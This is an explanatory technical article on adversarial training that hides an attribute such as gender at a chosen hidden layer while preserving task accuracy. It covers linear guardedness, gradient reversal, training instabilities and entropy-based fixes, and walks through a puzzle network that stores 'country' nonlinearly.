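# Adversarial training to hide an attribute at a chosen hidden layer while keeping task accuracy

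## What does it mean to hide an attribute at a hidden layer?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Their activations tend to carry more information about the input than the output requires. Hiding an attribute at a chosen hidden layer means training the network so that a probe, a small classifier that takes that layer's activation as its input, can no longer predict a chosen property of the input, called the hidden attribute. The network must still perform its main task, the prediction it was built to make.

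For example, a classifier might read short texts by men and women and predict whether the sentiment of each is positive or negative. Writing style gives some sign of the author's gender, so a network trained only on sentiment may well pick up gender too. We can split this network at one hidden layer into an encoder, which is everything up to and including that layer, and a head, which is everything after it. The head's only input is h, the activation at that layer, a list of perhaps 64 numbers. The attribute Z is the author's gender, coded as 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.

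The encoder has to hide gender while keeping the information needed to predict sentiment. An encoder that produces the same h for every text hides gender, but it also removes all information about sentiment. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) rules out this trivial solution by adding other terms to the training objective. The usual approach is to train an adversary, a classifier that tries to predict Z from h, alongside the network, and to train the encoder to make the adversary fail. A common way to do this is gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

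### Probes and how to score them

A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation, w·h + b, which a fixed function converts into a probability. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted such probes at many layers of image classifiers and blocked the probes' learning signal from reaching the network, so measuring a layer did not change it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of linear probes for the object in the picture fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers.

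That fall shows that the information became easier to read with depth. The amount of information about the object cannot have increased, because later layers compute everything from what earlier layers pass on (information theory calls this the data processing inequality). Training that hides an attribute can have the opposite effect, making Z hard to read from h by simple methods without removing the information.

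A nonlinear probe, usually a small network with its own hidden layer, can pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures. Even so, a poor score may mean either that the property is absent or that the probe is too weak to find it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research.

Accuracy is a poor score for a probe when one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of texts lack the attribute, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC instead. Draw one text with the attribute and one without, at random, and look at the probe's scores s for the two:

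AUROC = Pr[s(with) > s(without)] + ½ Pr[s(with) = s(without)]

A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe whose scores are unrelated to the attribute gets 0.5, regardless of the proportions of the two groups. Leakage is how far a probe's result is above 0.5.

### Three goals under one name

"The layer hides gender" can mean three different things: no linear probe can predict gender from h, no probe of any kind can, or the sentiment output does not depend on gender.

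*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) formalizes the difference between the two claims about probes. It defines a representation h as guarding an attribute Z against a family of predictors if access to h lowers the family's best average prediction loss by less than some small ε. When the family contains every possible predictor, this reduction in loss is the mutual information between h and Z, the standard measure of statistical dependence. When the family contains only linear predictors, the condition is much weaker.

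Zero mutual information means that h has exactly the same distribution for women as for men, so no probe, however large, can beat a constant guess. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) takes as its ideal keeping as much information about the original activation as possible while making h and Z independent. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes h and Z as linearly dependent if some weighted sum of h's components varies together with Z, and as nonlinearly dependent if f(h) does for some function f. Independence requires that no such f exists. But on a finite sample, a complicated enough f will always appear to work even if h and Z are independent, so any test has to be restricted to reasonably smooth functions. A researcher can therefore verify that a given set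 of probes fails, but cannot establish from a finite experiment that all probes would.

The claim about the output comes from fairness research. Edwards and Storkey call a classifier fair when it satisfies statistical parity, P(output = 1 | Z = 1) = P(output = 1 | Z = 0). The sentiment classifier would have to label texts by women positive as often as texts by men. Deleting a gender column from the data does not achieve this, since any remaining variable that correlates with gender still carries information about it.

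Satisfying parity is also not quite the same as ignoring gender. If the women in the data write more positive texts than the men, a head that ignores gender and judges sentiment correctly will violate parity. Testing whether the head uses gender requires an intervention. For example, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) uses a causal edit to remove a property from the activation, then measures the effect on the main task.

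Independence at h also guarantees parity, because the head computes its output from h alone. Most of the other implications fail. A layer can contain information that the head ignores. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander and colleagues, 2020) reports controlled synthetic tests in which probes recovered properties with high accuracy even when the task did not need them. The output can also reveal the attribute when no linear probe can recover it from the layer. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with a simple head that sorts inputs into four classes by weighted sums. Four clusters of equal size lie symmetrically in a plane, one per quadrant, and the attribute is present in two opposite quadrants. A linear probe does no better than a constant guess, but the head can identify the quadrant, which reveals the attribute. They also prove, under a simplifying assumption about the linear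 models involved, that this kind of leak cannot occur when the head has only two classes.

### Does the output need the attribute?

In fairness and privacy work, the hidden attribute is a protected attribute, and in principle nothing would be lost if it vanished from the layer altogether. In practice, it may correlate with the main task, and removing it then also removes information useful for that task. Edwards and Storkey used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. They saw a practical advantage in making the representation fair instead of the decision, because one party can remove the attribute from the activations and others can then build any predictors they want on top.

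Data holders have a related reason. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings, the activations that a large pretrained model produces for each image, instead of the images themselves. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the recipient may use embeddings of chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, but the same embeddings can reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, and so something about past treatment. Because a recipient can train any kind of probe, protection against linear probes covers only part of the risk, so He and colleagues also test nonlinear attackers.

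Some networks built for interpretability research must output the same attribute that they hide at a hidden layer. For example, the sentiment classifier could have an additional output, "mentions a country", with that attribute hidden at the layer. The head must then recover from h an attribute that linear probes fail to find there. h cannot be fully independent of the attribute, because the output cannot contain more information about it than h does, and the country output would fall to chance. The attribute therefore has to remain in h in a form that a weighted sum does not detect. Researchers want such networks as test cases, since a method for reading networks is easier to judge when the right answer is known. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* set one as a public competition, with eight yes/no features, one of which has no linear representation after a certain layer. Igor Pereverzev,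 a solver, reports in *One axis and two features* that this feature was "mentions a country", with an AUROC of 0.487 for a linear probe and 0.987 for a nonlinear one.

All this assumes a nonlinear head. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that any information a linear output layer uses must lie in fixed linear directions. They tested the converse by putting a small nonlinear head on a transformer trained to do division modulo 97. The head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Guessing would score about 1%, so the answer was still weakly linearly decodable. With other random starting points, the same set-up produced a layer from which the linear probe could decode the answer well. A nonlinear head therefore allows nonlinear storage but does not reliably produce it, so a trainer who wants a particular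 attribute hidden has to add training pressure to hide it.

### Linear guardedness and equal means

The linear goal is for an activation h to linearly guard Z, which means that, for every convex loss, no predictor of the form b + w·h has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is the logarithmic loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

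Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), which also supplies a formula for editing activations after training so that they meet this condition, proved that it comes down to something very simple. For an attribute with two values, h linearly guards Z exactly when the two groups have the same mean activation:

E[h | Z = 1] = E[h | Z = 0]

Suppose the two groups have equal mean activations, and take any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the group's mean activation. The means are equal, so the average prediction is the same for both groups, and always guessing it would do at least as well as the predictor.

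For the other direction, we start with w = 0 and the best constant guess under the logarithmic loss, which is p, the share of examples with Z = 1. At this point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two group means. If the means differ, the gradient is nonzero, and a small step of w in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. A constant guess can therefore be optimal only if the means agree.

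An encoder trained against a linear adversary therefore only needs to make two averages equal, which can hide very little. For example, suppose an activation is a single number x, which is 0 whenever the attribute is present and −1 or +1 with equal frequency whenever it is absent, and the two groups are equally large. Both means are 0. A logistic probe, the standard linear probe, learns a weight of zero and predicts a probability of one half for every example, giving a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Raising the weight to 1 with the bias b at 0 increases the average loss to about 0.753, because the loss rises more on the examples at +1 than it falls on those at −1.

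But x² is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, so it separates them perfectly. A head can do the same with two ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. One unit computes the positive part of x and the other the positive part of −x. Their sum is |x|, which is also 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient-based training under a linear constraint would find such arrangements and store protected attributes entirely nonlinearly.

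The word "convex" in the definition also matters, because the number of wrong answers is not a convex loss. A linear rule that predicts the attribute is absent whenever x is above 0.5 is right for every example with the attribute and half of those without, or 75% in all, even though the activation satisfies linear guardedness perfectly. Linear guardedness is also far from a guarantee of fairness. Belrose and colleagues prove that it gives every linear score the same average in both groups, but a decision based on whether the score passes a threshold can still treat the groups very differently. In this example, x passes the threshold for half of the group without the attribute and for none of the group with it.

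AUROC has a similar gap. If two thirds of the examples without the attribute are moved to −1 and one third to +2, their mean is still 0. A fitted logistic probe still outputs a constant, so its AUROC on the fitting data is exactly 0.5. But the raw number x, used as a score, ranks an example with the attribute above one without it two times in three. He and colleagues note more generally that equal means do not make every linear score uninformative, and that the guarantee applies to the sample whose means were equalised and may not hold on new data.

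## How does adversarial training hide an attribute?

Adversarial training turns the aim of making Z unreadable from h into a loss that gradient descent can work on. With θ for the encoder's parameters, ψ for the head's and φ for the adversary's, the objective is

min over θ and ψ, max over φ: T(θ, ψ) − λ·A(θ, φ)

T is the head's average loss on the main task, and A is the adversary's average loss in predicting Z. Both are usually the logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct answer. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much extra task loss is acceptable for one extra unit of adversary loss.

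The head's parameters appear only in T, so the head learns the main task. The adversary's parameters φ appear only in A, which has a minus sign in front of it. Maximising the expression over φ therefore minimises A, so the adversary learns to predict Z as well as it can. The encoder's parameters appear in both terms, and training adjusts them to lower T and raise A.

Raising A removes information only if the adversary is good. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, prove that the best possible adversary outputs the true probability of Z given h. That adversary's loss is H(Z) − I(Z; h), where H(Z) is the loss of the best constant guess and I(Z; h) is the mutual information between the attribute and the activation. The encoder cannot change H(Z), so it can raise this loss only by lowering the mutual information. Against the best linear adversary,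 the encoder can raise the loss to H(Z) just by making the group means equal. A real adversary is usually worse than the best of its kind because it is a few gradient steps behind an encoder that keeps changing. This lag causes many of the method's practical difficulties.

### One training step

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, showed that backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients from the output back to the input, can handle this min-max problem with one small addition. They placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer has nothing to learn. It passes h forward unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. One step on a batch of examples then runs as follows:

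1. The encoder computes h for each example.
2. The head predicts the main-task label from h, and the adversary predicts Z from h.
3. Backpropagation computes how each loss would change with the parameters of its own classifier and with h.
4. The reversal layer multiplies the adversary's gradient on h by −λ, and the encoder receives the sum of this and the head's gradient on h.
5. All parameters take a small step, of size μ, against the gradient they received.

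In symbols, the three updates are

θ ← θ − μ(∂T/∂θ − λ·∂A/∂θ)

ψ ← ψ − μ·∂T/∂ψ

φ ← φ − μ·∂A/∂φ

Without the minus sign in the first line, this would be ordinary training of a network with two outputs, and the encoder would learn to make Z easier to read.

Suppose h is a single number, equal to 0.5 for a text with Z = 1, and the adversary predicts p = σ(w·h), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and w = 1. The adversary assigns the correct answer a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622. The gradient of its loss with respect to h is (p − Z)·w = 0.622 − 1 = −0.378. An ordinary descent step of size 0.1 would raise h to 0.538 and increase that probability. With λ = 1, the reversal layer turns −0.378 into +0.378, so the same step lowers h to 0.462. The adversary's loss on this text rises from 0.47 to about 0.49.

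A text with Z = 0 and h = −0.5 moves the other way, to −0.462, so the distance between the two texts shrinks from 1 to 0.924. The adversary's own update uses the unreversed gradient and raises w from 1 to about 1.019. In a real network, training changes h only through θ, so each update moves the activations of all inputs at once, and the main task's gradient affects them at the same time.

When h has many components, the gradient from a linear adversary points only along the adversary's weight vector. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) derives that, to first order, a single step against a fixed linear adversary shrinks the activation's component along that vector and preserves the perpendicular components, assuming that the step changes the activation directly. Other features can therefore survive the training. A linear adversary also has to keep relearning,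 because if Z is readable along a second direction, the adversary's gradient doesn't push the encoder to change that direction until the adversary's weights turn towards it.

### History: from image domains to protected attributes

Ganin and Lempitsky had labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from another, and wanted a classifier trained on the labelled ones to work on both. The attribute they hid was the image's source, or "domain", rather than a personal attribute such as gender or race. In one test, the labelled images were handwritten digits on a plain background, and the unlabelled ones were digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Accuracy on the photographic digits was 57.5% without the adversary and 81.5% with it, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled photographic digits. The method failed when the network learned from handwritten digits and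 had to read house numbers in street photographs. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gave the method its usual name.

The goal was accuracy on the new domain, so some trace of the domain could remain in h without harm. Privacy and fairness require a stricter standard, because the remaining trace of the attribute is itself the problem.

Edwards and Storkey applied the idea to protected attributes in 2015, citing domain adaptation as their inspiration. They traced the adversarial principle to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on "predictability minimization", which trained each component of a representation to be independent of the others. Their algorithm updated the adversary on one batch and the rest of the network on the next, instead of using a reversal layer. They also trained a network to remove overlaid text from photographs of faces.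 Training required separate sets of photographs with and without text, but no matched pairs.

*Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026) adds gradient reversal to a model that scores how well generated audio fits a text description. The attribute to hide is the system that generated the audio. The adversary is a two-layer network attached to an intermediate layer.

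### Choices the trainer has to make

The adversary constrains only the layer it is attached to. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues placed a small two-layer network, the "scrubber", on top of the language model BERT and attached the adversary to the scrubber's output. On tweets labelled by the author's race, a newly trained probe had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 58.2 at the scrubber's output and 69.7 at BERT's output. Random guessing would score 50. Anyone who plans to share activations therefore has to attach the adversary to the layer they will share. When the choice of layer is open, Ganin and Lempitsky suggested basing it on the difference between the two domains' mean activations.

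The next choice is the adversary's depth. Ganin and Lempitsky mostly used three fully connected layers, with 1,024 units in each of the two hidden layers. A linear adversary takes less compute, but a nonlinear head may still be able to recover the attribute. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns more generally that a stronger adversary may still recover an attribute hidden from a weak one, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

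An untrained adversary's gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky started with λ at 0 and raised it towards 1 by the formula

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10t)) − 1

where t is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. They did not tune the schedule, yet the 2026 audio model still uses it. Others search for a good constant. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, varied λ for a sentiment classifier and found that the differences in error rates between two groups of authors shrank as λ rose from 0.01 to about 1. Above roughly 16 the classifier became more biased again.

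The trainer also decides how much the adversary learns between encoder updates. Edwards and Storkey found strictly alternating the two updates a useful default. It sometimes helped to freeze the adversary when its accuracy exceeded a threshold such as 90%, and to freeze the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below one such as 60%. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) trains a three-layer adversary for much longer, running 60 epochs (passes through the data) after every epoch of the main model and keeping the version that does best on held-out data. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, go further and train a classifier on a language model's activations until it stops improving, freeze it while they update the model, and retrain it before the next round.

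The basic objective does not protect features that the main task does not need. Edwards and Storkey added a decoder that reconstructs the input from h and a penalty on its squared error, so their objective has separately weighted terms for reconstruction, hiding and prediction. Reconstruction preserves information in general, but it may also favour keeping the hidden attribute, since that is part of the input. A trainer who knows which features must stay readable can instead train a small classifier on h for each one and add the classifiers' losses to T. Linear classifiers reward the encoder for keeping those features linearly readable.

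Labels for the hidden attribute are often scarce, but the adversary's loss does not involve the main-task labels, so the two losses can use different data. *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) removed the race labels from most of 100,000 training tweets. With 10% of the labels left, the trade-off between sentiment accuracy and fairness was nearly the same as with all of them. With 1%, training still reduced the bias, but accuracy was lower for the same level of fairness.

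### How the training goes wrong

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, called the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because wrong settings quickly made it diverge. The one-number example shows several ways this happens.

The encoder can get the weakest training signal when the attribute is easiest to read, because the adversary's gradient on h, (p − Z)·w, is close to zero when the adversary is right and confident. With w = 10 instead of 1, the text at h = 0.5 gets a probability of 0.993, and the gradient falls from −0.378 to −0.067. With w = 20 it is about −0.0009. Edwards and Storkey describe this as the key issue in the process, along with the opposite problem, where an incompetent adversary gives gradients that carry no useful information. Ganin and Lempitsky also tried training the encoder to minimise the adversary's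 loss on swapped labels, which is −ln(1 − p) for this text. At w = 10 that gives a gradient of 9.93 instead of −0.067, and it pushes h in the same direction as the reversed gradient would. They saw no significant improvement.

A different problem is that an attribute can seem hidden only because the adversary lags behind the encoder. If the encoder shrinks the activations from ±0.5 to ±0.05 while the adversary's weight w is still 1, the adversary's predictions become 0.512 and 0.488. But the encoder has only changed the scale, so a probe with w = 10 recovers the original predictions exactly.

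The encoder and adversary can also cycle instead of settling. Consider an example with no main task and λ = 1, where the group with Z = 1 is at h = a and the group with Z = 0 is at h = −a. In each step, a falls by μ(1 − p)w and w rises by μ(1 − p)a. The point (a, w) therefore moves at a right angle to the line joining it to the origin, and for very small steps it follows a circle. From a = 0.5 and w = 1, it reaches a = 0 with w at about 1.12. The groups now coincide, so no classifier can recover Z from h. But the gradient on h for the group with Z = 1 is still (0.5 − 1) × 1.12 = −0.56, larger than at the start, so the encoder pushes the groups past each other. The adversary's predictions are now wrong, and w begins to fall. When w reaches 0, the adversary outputs 0.5 for every text and performs at chance, even though the groups are 2.24 apart, more than twice the original distance. Then w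 turns negative and the cycle continues. With steps of realistic size, the circle slowly widens.

Roy and Boddeti found the same behaviour in a slightly larger linear example with an encoder, an adversary and a predictor, each with one weight. When the predictor's weight was fixed at zero, the encoder's and adversary's weights circled the solution without reaching it. In a full network, the main task and other parts of the training may damp such cycles, but these examples show why an adversary at chance is poor evidence that even a linear classifier can't recover the attribute.

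The encoder can also overshoot the solution and leave the attribute in a stable but inverted form. The adversary's loss has no upper limit. It is 0.69 when the adversary gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01, so against a slow adversary the encoder gains most by making it confidently wrong. With two classes, a classifier that is wrong 99% of the time reveals the attribute as well as one that is right 99% of the time, since anyone can invert its answers. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues saw this happen when they penalized the probability that the adversary gave to the correct class. For attributes with two values, the scrubber learned to make the adversary predict the opposite class, and a newly trained probe could still recover the attribute.

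### Making the adversary uncertain

One remedy is to reward the encoder for making the adversary uncertain instead of wrong. Roy and Boddeti replaced the reversed loss with the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which for two classes is highest when the prediction is 0.5. The adversary still minimises its ordinary loss. They point out that with three classes, the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the same loss if the first class is correct, even though the first prediction carries more information about the attribute. The second has higher entropy, so the new objective favours it.

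In the one-number example, the gradient of the entropy with respect to h is −w²·h·p(1 − p). It pulls each activation towards 0 and vanishes there, whatever the value of w, so the encoder stops where the groups meet. Consistent with this, the entropy version of Roy and Boddeti's linear example converged. Using entropy instead of the adversary's loss would make no difference against a perfectly fitted adversary, because the average entropy and the average loss are then equal, so the benefit comes entirely from how the encoder behaves while the adversary is imperfect. Entropy does not fix every problem caused by a lagging adversary. If w is 0, the gradient is also 0, even if the groups are far apart.

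Roy and Boddeti tested how well the attribute was hidden by freezing the encoder and training a new adversary. On artificial two-dimensional data, this adversary identified the hidden attribute with 70% accuracy when the encoder had been trained with the reversed loss and 63% when it had been trained with entropy. On photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, with the direction as the hidden attribute, the figures were 57% and 40%, and accuracy in recognising the person was 89% in both cases. Entropy hid the attribute better in both tests, but 40% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common directions.

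Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues built their method, Adversarial Scrubber, around the same entropy term and tested it on eight text datasets. They compared fresh probes on the scrubber's output with fresh probes on a BERT model trained only for the main task. In one set of tweets, the probes' F1 score for the author's race fell from 81.7 with BERT to 58.2 with the scrubber, while the score on the main task, sentiment, fell from 76.9 to 72.9. In another set of tweets, the F1 score for the author's gender fell from 68.6 to 48.6, about chance, and the main-task score did not drop. The method can also hide several attributes by adding an adversary for each. When it hid age and gender together, the probes' scores fell from 66.5 and 69.3 to about 54 for both.

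They kept the penalty on the correct class only for a dataset with three gender labels, where random guessing scores 33.3. The penalty alone left the gender score at 49.5, barely below the 51.0 for the model trained without an adversary. Adding entropy lowered it to 29.8. They also prove that the training converges without leaking the attribute, provided that the process converges and the adversary is strong enough to be optimal. These two conditions are the most in doubt in practice. Elazar and Goldberg had already reported in 2018 that a separately trained classifier can recover attributes from a layer even when the adversary does no better than chance on it.

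### Several adversaries

A single adversary can miss a trace of the attribute that several might find. But adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn nearly the same thing, so Han and colleagues, in their work on diverse adversaries, added a penalty to keep them apart. Each adversary has its own hidden layer, and the penalty grows with the overlap between these layers' activations, measured by the squared entries of the matrix products between them. This pushes the adversaries to find different ways of reading the attribute from h.

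The test used tweets in two varieties of English, one associated with African American authors. The main task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. In the training data, 80% of the tweets fell into two of the four combinations of language variety and sentiment, so the variety helped predict sentiment. In the test data, all four combinations were equally common. The results below are averages over ten runs, in percent. The gap is the difference between the two groups in the true positive rate, the share of positive examples that the classifier gets right. Linear probes fitted after training measured how accurately the language variety could be recovered, with 50% as chance.

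| Training | Main-task accuracy | Gap between groups | Probe at the hidden layer | Probe at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 | 31.8 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

Making the adversaries diverse narrowed the gap and made it more consistent, with a standard deviation across runs of 1.8 points instead of 3.5 for three ordinary adversaries. Accuracy rose because the shortcut that helps on the skewed training data is useless on the balanced test data. However, all three adversarial versions failed to hide the attribute at the hidden layer. After training, a linear probe on that layer still predicted the attribute correctly about 84% of the time, even though the adversaries took the same layer as input during training.

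Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the frozen pretrained network underneath, and conclude that the adversarial loss has to reach that network too. The frozen network can't be the whole explanation, because the trainable layers above it could have discarded the information. A sequence of linear projections applied after training lowered the hidden-layer figure to 66.6%, although main-task accuracy fell to 68.5%. The classifier became fairer mainly because its output relied less on the attribute.

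### Several layers and fully fitted probes

In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) attached linear adversaries to several layers at once. For each layer, they fitted a logistic probe with weight vector v and a small penalty on the size of v, which keeps the solution unique. They then changed the network's loss by adding ‖v‖², the squared length of the fitted weight vector. If the attribute is not linearly readable, the best v is zero. In the one-number example with groups at ±a and a penalty of (κ/2)v² on the probe, the fitted weight is about a/(2κ) for small a. The network's penalty is then about a²/(4κ²), a smooth quadratic with its minimum at a = 0, where the groups coincide.

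Using the length of v instead of the probe's loss makes the gradient harder to compute. At a probe's best fit, a tiny change in its weights does not change its loss, so the gradient of that loss can ignore how the fit responds to the encoder. Klochkov and colleagues show that the procedure then reduces to the usual alternation. A tiny change in the weights can change the length of v, so their method has to compute how the fitted weights shift when the activations do. It does this approximately, after a few probe updates per network update, and small batches can make it unstable. The network could also shrink v by scaling up its activations, which they prevent by normalising each layer's output.

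Klochkov and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a striped background whose angle depended on the digit, then tested them on digits without stripes. With an adversary at the last layer before the output, two networks reached 98% test accuracy, but a third, which narrowed sharply after its middle layers, reached only 84%. Adding an adversary at its widest middle layer raised this to about 98%. The researchers suggest that narrowing mixes the stripes with useful features, so removing the stripes afterwards also damages those features. Their rule is to attach adversaries to most of the layers whose output is much larger than that of the next layer.

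The probes are fit on a separate "concept dataset" of examples with and without the attribute, so the main training data need no attribute labels. In a network that classified photographs as professors or primary school teachers, a linear probe for gender fell to chance accuracy at the last layer. Probes for youth and eyeglasses lost only a little accuracy, although the objective had no term to protect those features.

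Results were mixed on standard benchmarks, which measure accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the model does worst. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the attribute was gender, this accuracy rose from 79.7% with ordinary training to 83.9%. When the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the attribute was the background, it fell from 85.5% to 68.2%. Klochkov and colleagues suspect that low-level features such as backgrounds are more deeply embedded in the network and harder to remove.

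Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, apply the idea of a fully fitted probe to unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained language model. Their method, PARS, minimises

F(θ) + α·R(θ) − β·P(θ, φ*(θ))

F is a loss that suppresses the unwanted answers, R preserves performance on everything else, and P is the average loss of probes at four layers. φ* is the best set of probes for the current model. The last term is the usual adversarial one, with the adversary's fit written into the objective. (R-LACE, an erasure method, uses a similar adversarial game after training, but it learns a projection of fixed activations instead of training the encoder.) Each probe in PARS generates text from the activations at its layer, rather than giving a yes/no classification, so the attribute is the unwanted text itself.

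On a benchmark of news articles, PARS and NPO, the unlearning method it builds on, both reduced word-for-word recall to below 1 on a 100-point scale. After 75 steps of further training on a small part of the forgotten material, the score rose to 41.5 for NPO and 26.8 for PARS. Recall of facts was then 50.1 for NPO and 45.3 for PARS. On a second benchmark, about invented authors, PARS leaked less than NPO before retraining (13.0 against 18.6), but both scored 20.4 afterwards. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, the leakage score for PARS was still 73.7 on the invented authors and 80.6 on the news, so repeated sampling could still recover much of the knowledge. The four probes needed 15% to 50% more memory, depending on the benchmark, and added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two.

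## Can a network hide an attribute at one layer and use it later?

A network can do this, and the one in BlueDot's 2026 puzzle is small enough that several people have worked out how. MiniLM, a pretrained language model, converts a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer network converts those into eight yes/no answers: whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a part of the body, whether it is a question, and whether its sentiment is positive. MiniLM's weights were frozen while the five layers were trained. A text can have several of these features. For example, "Do people in Peru eat rice?" is a question that mentions a country and a food. Each of the eight answers is right more than 95% of the time.

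The hidden attribute is "country", and it is hidden at layer L, which comes partway through the five layers and outputs 64 numbers after its ReLU. Solvers call L either the second or the third hidden layer. A linear probe at L predicts country no better than chance, but a nonlinear probe predicts it almost perfectly. For each of the other seven features, a linear probe has an AUROC of at least 0.995. BlueDot lists more than a hundred correct submissions, so there is little doubt that country is the hidden attribute.

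One solver measured the accuracy of linear probes for country at different layers. It was 99% at the layer before L, 43% at L and 96% at the layer after. The 43% is below chance, but inverting the probe's answers would only raise its accuracy to 57%. The network's own answers about country are 96.4% accurate, so the head has recovered almost all the information about country it needs one layer after L.

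### One shape, three descriptions

Solvers described the hidden form of country in three ways that sound incompatible: as a small magnitude along the direction for food, as closeness to the centre of a plane, and as an exclusive-or with food. (The exclusive-or of two yes/no values is yes when exactly one of them is yes.)

The weights of a linear probe for food define a direction in the 64-dimensional space of activations. Projecting an activation onto this "food axis" gives a number, u, which is positive for texts that mention food and negative for the rest. The absolute value of u is small for texts that mention a country and large for texts that do not.

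The solver who found this began with a quadratic score, xᵀAx + w·x + b, which had an AUROC of 0.973. Here x holds the activation's coordinates along the eight directions in which activations vary most. The matrix A determines how strongly the score curves in each direction, and the score curved more than three times as strongly in one direction as in any other. That direction was close to the food axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 would mean the same direction. The solver then used u² alone and got an AUROC of 0.976. The four combinations of the two features were about equally common, with 365 to 386 texts each, so the result does not come from countries and foods tending to appear in the same texts.

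Round numbers make the arrangement easier to see. Suppose the four kinds of text sit at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on the food axis:

| The text mentions | Position u | Sign of food s | s × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| food but no country | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| food and a country | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| a country but no food | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| neither | −3 | −1 | 3 |

The two country groups have an average position of 0, and so do the two groups without a country. These equal means satisfy the condition for linear guardedness, so a fitted logistic probe cannot predict country. Food is still easy to read from the sign of u.

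The last column shows how the magnitude relates to the exclusive-or. Because s always has the same sign as u, multiplying them gives |u|, and a threshold at 2 then separates the country texts from the others. The solver who described the code as an exclusive-or did much the same with the real activations. They first found the direction that separates country from non-country among texts with the same food label. They then projected the activations onto that direction and multiplied by the sign of food, which raised a linear probe's accuracy from 43% to 93%.

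To see where the exclusive-or comes from, let r be yes if a text lies to the right of the middle of its own food group. Those middles are at 2 and −2, so r is yes for the texts at 3 and −1 and no for the texts at 1 and −3. Country is then exactly the exclusive-or of food and r. The same thing can be written as a product. With f = +1 for food and −1 for no food, and c = +1 for a country and −1 for none, the positions in the table are

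u = 2f − f·c

Country appears only after multiplication by food, and the product averages out to zero when half the texts mention food.

This also explains why another solver's search for an exclusive-or found nothing. That search took every pair of the other seven labels and compared country with their AND, OR and exclusive-or. The best of the 63 combinations agreed with country 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. The search could not have found r, because it covered only labels and r is a position within the layer that has no label. It does rule out a simpler explanation, that country follows from two of the other answers and doesn't need to be stored separately.

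The plane shows the same structure more fully. A solver found it by training small nonlinear probes that first had to compress the 64 numbers into a few weighted sums. The probe predicted country with 94.7% accuracy from one sum and 97.3% from two, slightly better than a probe given all 64 numbers (96.7%). The two sums define the plane, where the country texts form four small clusters around the centre and the other texts lie farther out. A text's direction from the centre predicts whether it mentions food (98.3% accuracy) and whether its sentiment is positive (98.0%), but it predicts country with only 46.3% accuracy, which depends instead on the text's distance from the centre.

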